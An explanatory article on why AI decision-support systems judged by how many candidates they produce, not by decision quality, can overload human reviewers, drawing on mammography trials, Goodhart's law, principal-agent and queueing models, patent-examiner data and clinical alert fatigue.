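# AI decision support judged by the number of recommendations instead of the quality of decisions

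## What is the difference between producing more candidates and making better decisions?

AI decision support is software that helps people choose, usually by searching a large number of cases and picking out the few that seem to need action. Armies use it to nominate targets, social media companies to find posts that break their rules, insurers to find suspect claims and employers to shortlist applicants. A person then approves, rejects or changes each proposal, at least officially. Whoever runs such a system can judge whether it works by counting the proposals or timing how fast they are produced, or by checking whether the decisions that followed were right.

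A *candidate* is a case that the system proposes for action, and the *reviewer* is the person who must approve, reject or change it before anyone acts. *Candidate throughput* is the number of candidates a system produces, or an organisation processes, in a given time. *Decision quality* is how often the final decisions are right, weighted by the benefit of right decisions and the harm of wrong ones (wrongly bombing a house is far worse than wrongly removing a joke). Throughput and quality often rise together, but a system can produce five times as many candidates while the decisions improve only a little or get worse.

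### From score to outcome

In most of these systems, a model scores every case by how likely it is to warrant action. Someone chooses a threshold, and every case that scores above it becomes a candidate. A reviewer then accepts or rejects each candidate. If the reviewer accepts it, action follows, and an outcome may show, sometimes much later, whether the action was right.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for each of these steps from Germany's breast-screening programme. The AI system had a feature called a safety net. The radiologist first read the scan without help. If the radiologist called it unsuspicious but the AI had scored it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted the radiologist to look again. The AI group included 260,739 women,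 and 3,959 of their scans scored high enough to trigger the safety net. Radiologists saw an alert for 2,233 of these and accepted 1,077. Of the women concerned, 541 came back for further tests, and 204 had cancer.

Any of those numbers could be given as the answer to "how much did the AI find?", and the largest is nearly twenty times the smallest. Throughput figures come from the early steps and count scans above the threshold, alerts shown on the screen, and alerts dealt with. Decision quality can be measured only at the last step, after a biopsy, and even then only partly. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and unless a colleague raised the same concern, those women had no further tests that could show who was right. Doctors also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans in this group that the software had tagged as normal, which no count of alerts would include.

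### What a looser threshold buys

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that warrant action. *Precision* is the share of candidates that warrant action, and *recall* is the share of cases warranting action that the system proposes as candidates. A *false positive* is a candidate that does not warrant action.

A hypothetical system scores 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 warrant action, a base rate of 1%. Its owner can set a strict or loose threshold for recommending action.

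| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct candidates | 600 | 850 |
| False positives | 400 | 4,150 |
| Cases missed | 400 | 150 |
| Precision | 60% | 17% |
| Recall | 60% | 85% |

Output rises fivefold, but correct finds rise by 42%. Of the 4,000 added candidates, only 250 are correct, or one in sixteen. That is well below the 17% precision of the whole batch, which includes the 1,000 strong candidates from the top of the list. If the scores carry any information, true cases are concentrated near the top and become rarer further down the list. If the system proposed all 100,000 cases, it would have perfect recall, twenty times the output of the loose setting, and 1% precision, the same as picking cases at random.

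The base rate matters even more than the threshold. Write *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly proposes. Then

precision = *R* × *b* / (*R* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With the loose threshold, *R* is 85% and *f* is 4.2% (4,150 out of 99,000). If the same system ran at the same setting on a population in which 10% of cases warranted action, its precision would be 69%. So a system that did well in a trial on a sample with a high proportion of true cases can produce mostly false positives when it is used on everyone, even if the software hasn't changed.

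The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators, who take a lie-detector test more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. A threshold that catches 16 of the 20 also flags about 1,600 innocent people. With a somewhat weaker test, set to catch half of the liars, a person who fails has an 81% chance of being deceptive if half of those tested are deceptive, but a 0.4% chance if only one in a thousand is. The council also noted that, for a test of given accuracy, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, while a more accurate test can reduce both.

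These figures describe candidates before review. A perfect reviewer would reject all 4,150 false positives, so the loose threshold would lead to 850 right actions instead of 600, though it would require a lot of reading. A reviewer who approved everything would cause 4,150 *wrongful actions*, meaning actions on false positives that review failed to stop. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, depending partly on volume. According to Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), proper review is possible only while the number of candidates times the time each one needs fits within the reviewers' hours.

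### When finding more is better

The 250 extra finds have value, since the strict threshold misses 400 of the 1,000 cases that warrant action. Missed cases usually go unnoticed, so a critic can easily count only the false positives and overlook the misses. In the invented example, the loose threshold adds 15 false positives for each extra find. That may be reasonable when the find is a tumour and the false positive is an unneeded appointment, but few people would accept it for air strikes.

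Breast screening gives the best evidence that a system that finds more can be better. In the German study, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. They also called back slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. The extra candidates from the software's safety net were useful too. It flagged under 1% of scans for a second look, and radiologists rejected about half of these alerts, but 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after an alert was accepted. It probably helped that there were few alerts and that radiologists spent time on them. The median reading time was 99 seconds for a safety-net scan and 16 seconds for one that the software had tagged as normal.

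The study was observational, and radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI, so some of the gain could come from how they chose. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, does not have that weakness. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that the trial assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard reading, and that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with no significant rise in false positives and 44.2% less reading work.

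These gains differ from the one in the table above because precision improved along with recall. Screeners found more cancers without calling back more women, and in the German study 17.9% of the women called back had cancer, up from 14.9%. A looser threshold would have raised recall but lowered precision. Someone who saw only the number of alerts could not tell whether the process had become more accurate or the threshold had been loosened.

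Even the number of cancers found does not fully measure the quality of decisions. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women in the German study, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that stays inside the milk ducts and does not always become dangerous. The number of cancers that turn up between screenings is a harder test, since screening missed many of them. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reported that the Swedish trial had 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial established that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure. That is a strong result when combined with the extra cancers found and the lighter workload, and counting alerts could not have shown it.

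### Why organisations count output

To get that last figure, the researchers had to wait for cancers to appear, which also shows why most organisations settle for counting candidates. The count is available as soon as the software has run, takes almost no effort to collect, and can be assigned to a particular team, product or quarter. Outcomes come later, and people argue about them. Two moderators can read the same rule differently, and a claimant who gives up under questioning may have been a fraud or may just have been tired. By then, several people have usually contributed to the decision, so it is hard to say who was responsible for its success or failure.

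In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 management article, Kerr (1995) attributed bad reward systems partly to a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much weight on whatever is easy to see. One of his examples is the health claims division of an American insurance company. The company wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by the cheques that policyholders returned and the complaints they sent. Policyholders complained when it underpaid them but mostly kept quiet when it overpaid them, so the measure missed most overpayments. The company also tracked the share of all claims that staff paid within two days, which discouraged them from writing to a doctor to clear up an ambiguous bill. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

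Kerr's example from Broward County, Florida, is closer to paying per candidate. Courts there paid psychiatrists $325 for an examination if they found the person mentally incapacitated and $125 if they found the person competent. Of 598 proceedings that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr clearly thought the fees explained this result. They may have, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell, because nobody knows how many of the people examined were actually incapacitated. If families brought cases only when a relative was in serious difficulty, a high share of incapacity findings would be correct.

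He also noticed that the people who would normally evaluate a new programme are often the ones who persuaded management to buy it. They have little desire for a formal test and tend to collect success stories, and a large number of candidates makes a very good one.

### Goodhart's law

Counting output does little harm until someone acts on the count. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in writing about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. Goodhart's law is commonly stated more generally as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

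In a well-known case, the government required English emergency departments to see patients within four hours. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the social-research foundation ISRF, recounts the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's finding that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations elsewhere while waiting times were being measured. Hospitals also kept patients in ambulances until someone could see them in time, and put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Recorded waiting times improved, but some patients were waiting outside in ambulances instead.

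A measure can fail even when nobody games it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four kinds of failure, each of which has a counterpart in candidate counts. Regressional failure occurs because a measure never matches the goal exactly, so raising it also raises things other than the goal, as when more candidates bring more false positives. Extremal failure occurs when the link between measure and goal changes at extreme values, as when the first 1,000 candidates contain 600 finds and the next 4,000 contain 250. Causal failure occurs when raising the measure doesn't advance the goal because the measure never caused it. For example, a fraud team flags many claims because its district has a lot of fraud, and ordering a team in a quiet district to flag as many will not improve its work. Adversarial failure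 occurs when people game the measure, for instance by splitting one case into several.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which is roughly how often very large gaps between the two occur. If the measure is the number of candidates, the weak form would mean that extra proposals waste everybody's time, and the strong form would mean that decisions end up worse than before the push, for example because reviewers with 5,000 candidates also check the good ones less well.

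### Two tasks and one reviewer

Goodhart's law describes a pattern but doesn't explain its mechanism. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave one for cases where a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their first example from industry is a worker paid by the piece, who may produce more at the expense of quality if volume is easy to measure and quality is not.

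The core of the model fits a reviewer well. Suppose the reviewer divides attention between closing candidates (*v*) and checking them properly (*q*). The employer can count *v* and cannot see *q*, so pay takes the form

pay = *a* × *v* + fixed wage,

where *a* is the bonus for each unit of measured work. Effort costs the reviewer *C*(*v* + *q*), which depends only on the total, since an hour of checking is as tiring as an hour of closing. Now compare one more hour of each. Both cost the same. The hour of closing earns *a* and the hour of checking earns nothing. For any bonus above zero, however small, a reviewer who cares only about pay and effort spends every hour on closing.

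Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work without extra pay and, up to that amount, do not mind how they divide it. Without a bonus, they will therefore split their time as the employer asks. So if the work is worthless without the part nobody can measure, the best contract of this form pays a fixed wage and no bonus. This holds even if the employer counts the measurable part more accurately, because the other part still goes unmeasured.

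The all-or-nothing answer depends on the assumption that the two tasks compete hour for hour. In the more general version the best bonus is proportional to

*B*<sub>v</sub> − *B*<sub>q</sub> × (*C*<sub>vq</sub> / *C*<sub>qq</sub>).

Here *B*<sub>v</sub> and *B*<sub>q</sub> are the values to the employer of a little more closing and a little more checking, *C*<sub>vq</sub> is the extent to which work on one task makes further work on the other harder, and *C*<sub>qq</sub> is how quickly checking becomes harder as the reviewer does more of it. When the tasks compete, *C*<sub>vq</sub> is positive and the bonus should shrink, possibly below zero. When they help each other, as could happen if handling many cases teaches a reviewer what to look for, *C*<sub>vq</sub> is negative and rewarding volume encourages checking too. The simple version of the model leaves out reviewers' consciences and reputations,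 so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proposed putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a different one. Having software propose candidates and a person check them seems to divide the work this way. The software has no pay incentive, and in principle the reviewer could take as long as each case needs. But people still choose the threshold, sell the system and report its results, and if they are judged by the number of candidates, they have a reason to make the system produce more. If managers then judge the reviewer by cases closed, the reviewer's job again combines an easily measured task with one that is hard to measure.

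### Three questions for each field

Showing that any of this happened in a particular army, company or agency requires evidence, not just a model of incentives. Separate evidence is needed on whether anyone rewarded volume (through pay, targets, promotion or praise), whether review shrank (in time per candidate or in the share of candidates that a person examined), and whether decisions got worse, judged by outcomes.

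An organisation can produce more candidates without making better decisions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The company measured output by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally checks before it is merged. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored, so the arrangement resembled decision support, with AI drafting changes and people approving them.

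The company set a volume target and reached it in the tenth month, but it is less clear whether the target caused the rise. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and grew as each developer adopted the tools. Engineers also did not inflate the count by splitting their work into smaller changes, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

Human review did not keep up with the number of proposals, which rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. The share of proposals reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of proposals to 84%.

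On the third question, He and colleagues found no sign of harm. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures are coarse and short-term, and would miss hidden defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company's own measure, the number of merged changes, could not have shown the drop in human review.

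## Why does human review weaken when there are more candidates than reviewers can check?

A review team has a fixed number of hours, while the owner of a system can multiply its candidates by changing one setting. Naito, who studies patent offices, courts and scientific journals that receive floods of AI-assisted submissions, writes the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

Reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors once *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, because they have to skip some items or hurry through them. Here *V* is the number of items that need review in a given period, *L* is the time it takes to review one item as thoroughly as the institution requires, and *C* is the *review capacity*, the total reviewer time available in that period. According to Naito, reviewers in this position keep approving items and reporting their throughput as before, but they decide in batches or go by the applicant's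 reputation.

Suppose a share *p* of the candidates are false positives and reviewers catch a share *d* of those. Then

false positives caught = *V* × *p* × *d*

false positives missed = *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

Reviewers record each rejection, so the institution knows how many bad recommendations they caught. Each bad recommendation they miss goes into the files as an approval and looks like any correct approval. An audit may expose some of these errors later, and so may a complaint or appeal if the person affected knows about the decision and can challenge it.

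In an earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), Naito argues that institutions correct themselves only in response to errors they detect. If review gets worse, they detect fewer errors, and their internal quality figures may even improve. Naito expects the correction to come late and suddenly, when a lawsuit or investigation exposes one error and people look for others like it. The argument is conditional, and Naito does not test it on any institution.

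If AI becomes more accurate, *p* will fall, but *V* may rise at the same time. In Naito's example, an agency receives three times as many applications while its error rate halves, so it makes 50% more harmful approvals than before.

Naito calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and *L* is hard to estimate because review time varies. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes much less time to review than one with fifty claims and 120 pages. The condition also matters less where the institution controls how many candidates come in, so Naito leaves out AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff.

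### Sharing 300 hours among more candidates

Suppose the reviewers in the earlier threshold example have 300 hours and divide them equally among the candidates. They can spend 18 minutes on each of the 1,000 candidates from the strict threshold, or 3.6 minutes on each of the 5,000 from the loose one. Suppose also that they never reject a correct candidate and catch a false one with probability 1 − exp(−*t*/6), where *t* is the number of minutes spent on it. Each additional minute then adds less to the chance of catching a false candidate than the minute before.

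| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Minutes per candidate | 18 | 3.6 |
| False positives | 400 | 4,150 |
| Share of false positives caught | 95% | 45% |
| False positives caught | 380 | 1,870 |
| Wrongful actions | 20 | 2,280 |
| Right actions | 600 | 850 |
| Share of candidates rejected | 38% | 37% |

Loosening the threshold raises the number of wrongful actions about 114-fold because three increases multiply. There are five times as many candidates, false positives make up twice as large a share of them, and reviewers are eleven times as likely to miss a false positive. The share of actions that are right falls from 97% to 27%.

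A manager who saw only the reviewers' own figures would probably be pleased. The team handles five times as many candidates, catches nearly five times as many errors, and rejects almost the same share as before. The two rejection rates are this close by coincidence, but any rejection rate depends both on how many candidates deserve rejection and on how carefully people check them. The rate can therefore stay about the same when the candidates get worse and the checking becomes less careful.

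The loose threshold also leads to 250 more right actions, but adds about nine wrongful ones for each. It is worthwhile only if a right action does more than about nine times as much good as a wrongful one does harm.

The harm comes from acting on candidates that reviewers have skimmed or never opened, not from the longer list itself. If the reviewers spent their 18 minutes on each of the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates and dropped the other 4,000, they would get exactly the same results as with the strict threshold. If the organisation acted on those 4,000 unread, it would take about 3,770 wrongful actions.

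The example also leaves out the work that follows a rejection. Naito includes this "response" in the time per item, along with identifying the kind of statement and judging whether it is right. If each rejection took five minutes to write up, 1,870 rejections would take 156 of the 300 hours.

### How much depends on the curve

The exponential curve comes from search theory. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) explains that Koopman derived it in 1946 for a searcher who looks steadily without knowing where the object is. The 6 in the formula is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error when there is one. Nobody measured that number, and reading a case file may not be much like scanning for a hidden object, so other assumptions are worth testing too.

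| Assumption about review | Wrongful actions, strict | Wrongful actions, loose |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 95%, however little time they have | 20 | 210 |
| Finding an error takes 2 minutes on average | 0 | 690 |
| Finding an error takes 6 minutes on average | 20 | 2,280 |
| Finding an error takes 20 minutes on average | 160 | 3,470 |
| Reviewers need 3 minutes to open and read the file, then 6 on average | 30 | 3,760 |
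| Chance of catching an error is 1 − 1/(1 + *t*/6) | 100 | 2,590 |

The last row uses a flatter curve, which *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) offers as an alternative to the exponential.

Wrongful actions rise in every row, but by very different amounts. In the top row they rise tenfold even though hurrying does no damage, because the looser threshold lets in ten times as many false positives. When errors are easy to spot, 3.6 minutes is enough to catch most of them. The loose threshold does worst in the fifth row, because reviewers spend most of the 3.6 minutes opening the file. To know which row it is in, an organisation would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch at different speeds.

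If *p* is constant, the exponential curve also implies that as volume grows, the number of errors caught keeps rising towards a ceiling (about 2,490 if *p* stays at 83%), while the number missed grows without limit. The institution can see only the number caught, which never falls and so gives no warning that more errors are being missed.

### Why a queue makes checking more expensive

The reviewers in the example split their hours mechanically. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) instead asks how much a reviewer should check when cases keep arriving and every minute spent on one delays the rest. The paper focuses on AI drafts, such as code or answers to customers, but also names claims and content moderation among the tasks that queue for human attention.

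They start with the chance that an error survives *r* hours of review:

*p*(*r*) = *p*<sub>∞</sub> + (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>∞</sub>) × e<sup>−*κr*</sup>.

The chance falls from *p*<sub>0</sub> with no review to *p*<sub>∞</sub> with unlimited review, where *p*<sub>∞</sub> is the share of errors that no amount of reading would reveal. *κ* is the reviewer's skill at checking, and a reviewer with a higher *κ* catches more errors per hour. The curve in the 300-hour example is the special case where *p*<sub>∞</sub> is zero and *κ* is 10 per hour.

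An error that survives may come back as a complaint, an audit or a repair, and the same team has to deal with it. The human time that a case takes is therefore

*r* + *M* × *w*,

where *M* is 1 if an error got through and 0 if not, and *w* is the time needed to put it right. Most cases take the review time and nothing more, while a few take many times as long.

Those few matter because of how queues work. In a standard formula from the 1930s, the average wait before anyone starts on a case is

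wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *m*,

where *m* is the average time per case, *ρ* is the fraction of the time that the team is busy, and *c* is the standard deviation of the time per case divided by its average. When *ρ* goes from 50% to 90%, the first term goes from 1 to 9. The middle term grows when some cases take much longer than others, even if the average stays the same.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, a case takes 60 minutes by hand, with little variation. With AI, review takes 30 minutes, but 15% of cases come back for long repairs, so the average falls only to 51 minutes and the times vary much more. If one case arrives every two hours, the calculated average wait rises from 33 minutes without AI to 42 minutes with it, even though the team spends less time per case. AI shortens the wait only when cases arrive often enough to keep a team working by hand busy more than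 about 76% of the time.

The next step is the reviewer's decision. After a quick look, the reviewer estimates the risk *π* that the case contains an error. An error that gets through costs *K*, and an hour of the reviewer's time costs *θ*, because everyone else in the queue waits an hour longer. Leaving aside errors that review can never find, the reviewer chooses *r* to minimise

*θ* × *r* + *K* × *π* × e<sup>−*κr*</sup>.

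The solution is to let the case through unchecked if *π* is below *θ*/(*κK*), and otherwise to review it for

*r* = (1/*κ*) × ln(*κKπ*/*θ*).

As the queue grows, *θ* normally rises, and the reviewer then approves more cases without review and spends less time on each of the others. Every reviewed case ends with the same remaining risk, *θ*/(*κK*), so if *θ* triples, that risk triples too.

Bartolucci and Vivo also simulate a change in the mix of cases that makes more of them risky, and find that a case of the same risk then gets less review. The extra checking and repairs lengthen the queue, *θ* rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the minimum risk at which a case is checked rises from 11% to 33%. Under their formula, review time falls from 46 minutes to 13 for a case with a 50% risk of error, and from 19 minutes to none for a case with a 20% risk.

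This is a strong result, but it comes from a simple model with illustrative numbers. Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team as a single pool of attention and note that *θ* need not always rise with load. They also assume that nobody places errors on purpose. That assumption fits fraud and content moderation poorly, because people who learn what gets little scrutiny can place errors just below the threshold.

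*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) models someone who runs one imperfect test after another while a queue builds up. Under certain conditions, the best policy is to stop testing sooner as the queue lengthens, and sometimes even to give a diagnosis that contradicts the test results. People may follow such rules badly. In the laboratory experiment *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped too soon when the queue was short and too late when it was long.

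### Whose costs the reviewer counts

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, checking less is the right choice if *K*, the cost of an error, and *θ*, the cost of review time, are set correctly. An organisation that judges itself by throughput is likely to get both wrong. If managers count closed cases, an hour of careful reading reduces the reviewer's credit as well as delaying other cases, so *θ* is higher than it should be. *K* tends to be too low because it includes only the errors that come back to the reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an AI system looks artificially cheap when customers or other departments bear the cost of its errors. If a reviewer counts only half of the true cost of an error, the threshold for checking doubles.

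Huang and colleagues model this difference between the worker's loss from an error and the institution's. A worker chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result, weighing their own benefits, losses and effort. In the illustrative settings, the institution loses 12 units from a failure and the worker loses 6. They find that workers can rationally hand over too much and check too little from the institution's point of view, even without any bias or mistaken belief about the AI. Someone slightly worse at checking than a colleague may not check at all, because below a certain level of skill, checking is no longer worth the effort to the worker.

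*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers' "good-enough" review of their coding agents' output as a practical adaptation to limited time, not laziness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that participants in research on overreliance checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. If reviewers respond to effort and consequences in this way, reminding them to be careful will probably not change their behavior much.

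### When AI does relieve an overloaded team

None of this means that AI always adds to the load. Suppose a team is getting more work than it can do by hand, so that its queue grows without end. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI can help only if

*r* + *p*(*r*) × average repair time < time to do the case by hand.

This condition depends on how long people spend reading the output and repairing what they missed, not on how long the software takes to produce a draft. The team also has to send enough of its cases through the AI route. With the figures above (51 minutes against 60) and 1.1 cases arriving per hour, at least 61% of cases would have to go that way. At 1.2 cases per hour, even 100% would not be enough. AI gives real relief in cases like the Swedish breast-screening trial, where the reading load was much lighter.

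Bartolucci and Vivo assume a fixed number of arriving cases, but a system that nominates candidates often changes that number. In their illustration, AI cuts the time per case by 15%, so an 18% increase in cases would use up the whole saving. The loose threshold in the earlier example increased cases by 400%. Software bought to reduce reviewers' load can therefore increase it if the organisation also starts proposing more candidates. Naito proposes limiting what enters review because of how fast the load grows.

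### How economising differs from automation bias

The reviewers in these models know how often the system is wrong, and they check less because their time is more useful elsewhere. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking, and it can occur even when reviewers have plenty of time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists it alongside the gradual loss of the skill needed to judge the output and decision fatigue, in which a long run of approval requests makes approval a reflex.

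Bartolucci and Vivo's formula helps separate three causes of weaker review. A long queue raises *θ*, the value placed on time. Automation bias makes the reviewer underestimate *π*, the risk. Loss of skill lowers *κ*, so the reviewer catches fewer errors in the same hour.

Underestimating how common false positives are and becoming slower at finding errors can each do damage on their own. Suppose 18 minutes is the right amount of checking for the 1,000 candidates under the strict threshold. Reviewers who believe false positives are ten times rarer than they are would stop after about four minutes, and wrongful actions would rise from 20 to about 200, even though nobody was short of time. If reviewers used all 18 minutes but took twice as long as before to find errors, there would be about 90 wrongful actions.

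Lijo calculates the time lost to such over-trust. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and letting it through takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. A worker who is right about the AI's error rate should check until 0.85% of the outputs still contain an error, whether the AI is wrong 2% or 10% of the time. A better AI therefore makes this worker faster but no more accurate, until it is reliable enough not to check at all. A worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of what it is can appear to save 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the time taken up by the extra errors is counted. The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that over-trust never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors, whatever the curve. Measuring only speed will therefore tend to reward over-trust.

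A reviewer who trusts the system too much is hard to tell from one who sees little at stake, because both approve quickly and miss errors. Lijo makes this point about consultants who worked faster with AI but were wrong more often on a task it did badly. The published data fit either explanation. An experiment could separate them by raising the stakes, which would make reviewers who had seen little at stake check more, or by telling reviewers the true error rate, which would make those who had trusted the system too much check more.

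Skill is harder to restore. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that a rule can guarantee a person the power to intervene without ensuring that they can still tell when to do so. Naito's *The Supervision Paradox* suggests that reading a lot of AI text shifts a person's sense of what is normal, so that even an attentive reviewer stops noticing subtle errors. Naito bases this on general theories of perception, and it remains a conjecture.

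These problems probably reinforce each other. A reviewer who skims because the queue is long finds fewer errors, and may conclude that there are fewer to find. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes how a more reliable system can also weaken the economic incentive to supervise it, to the point where an organisation might prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Extra reviewers would shorten the queue, but would not correct a mistaken belief about the system or restore lost skill.

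## What do experiments and field data show about reviewers under load?

The congestion models predict that reviewers with less time per case will miss more errors, but they can't predict the size of the effect. The best field measurement comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study how the same people do the same job in less time. Their data covered about 9,000 examiners and 1.16 million applications.

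### Patent examiners who lost hours

A patent examiner's job is a lot like a reviewer's, though the study doesn't involve AI. The examiner approves or rejects a proposal to grant a patent. To reject it, the examiner usually has to search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and show that the invention isn't new or would have been obvious to a specialist. Obviousness takes longest to show, because the examiner has to piece several documents together. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it is supposed to grant it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. They have a quota of credits, which they earn mainly for making a first decision and closing the case, and the office checks their progress every two weeks.

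The hours in the table are for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. The last three columns cover all fields and show the change, in percentage points, from the lowest grade in the study.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Share of applications granted | Same, allowing for years of experience | Share of those patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
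| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 | −2.4 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 | −4.8 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 | −5.6 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 | −6.3 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 | −6.5 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 | −7.0 |

Examiners with fewer hours also searched less. The share of a patent's listed prior art that came from the examiner instead of the applicant averaged 55%, and it fell by 2 to 5 points between the lowest and highest grades. The share of rejections based on obviousness averaged 45% and fell by about 5 points.

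The last column is a check on whether decisions got worse. It uses 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. On average, 44% of these patents won approval from both foreign offices, and patents from top-grade examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to do so than patents from the lowest grade. The extra patents were only a minority of what top-grade examiners granted, so they must have been well below average to lower the figure that much. A refusal abroad doesn't prove that a US patent is invalid, but a general fall in the success rate is hard to explain if the decisions were equally good.

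Promotion changes more than hours, so Frakes and Wasserman checked other explanations. They compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so the result can't be explained by the office promoting lenient people. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical group, and the share that applicants had already filed abroad, which an examiner can't influence, did not change with grade. Experience doesn't explain the result either. Within a grade, examiners eventually granted a smaller share of applications as the years passed, and then the share jumped at the next promotion. Pay rises within a grade, which did not change their hours, did not make them more lenient.

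Reduced supervision is harder to rule out. The last two promotions in the table also give examiners the right to sign off some or all of their own decisions. Grants also rose after the earlier promotions, which do not give that right, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks. If examiners were doing less work because they were checked less, one would expect all kinds of rejection to fall. The most time-consuming kind fell most, which fits a shortage of time better.

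Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as those in the lowest grade. That wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, since slower examination delays useful inventions and courts can strike down bad patents later. But by their rough calculation, savings on lawsuits would more than cover the examiners' extra pay. They also suggest that the office may give examiners too little time because its backlog is easier to see and measure than the quality of its decisions, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

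### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Patent examiners who were short of time approved more, but doctors who get too many computer alerts often dismiss them, a pattern known as alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Their software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

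For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that held within a single visit, clinicians would accept 1.4 times as many reminders when shown two as when shown one, 1.47 times as many when shown three, and only 1.2 times as many when shown five. Adding reminders beyond about three would therefore reduce the total accepted, and the median in the study was already 3.2 per visit. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

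These figures compare different clinicians, so some of the difference may come from their patients, although the analysis adjusted for the number of illnesses. They also measure whether clinicians accepted reminders, which doesn't show whether their decisions were right. A doctor who dismisses a reminder for the third time may have had a good reason to dismiss it the first time.

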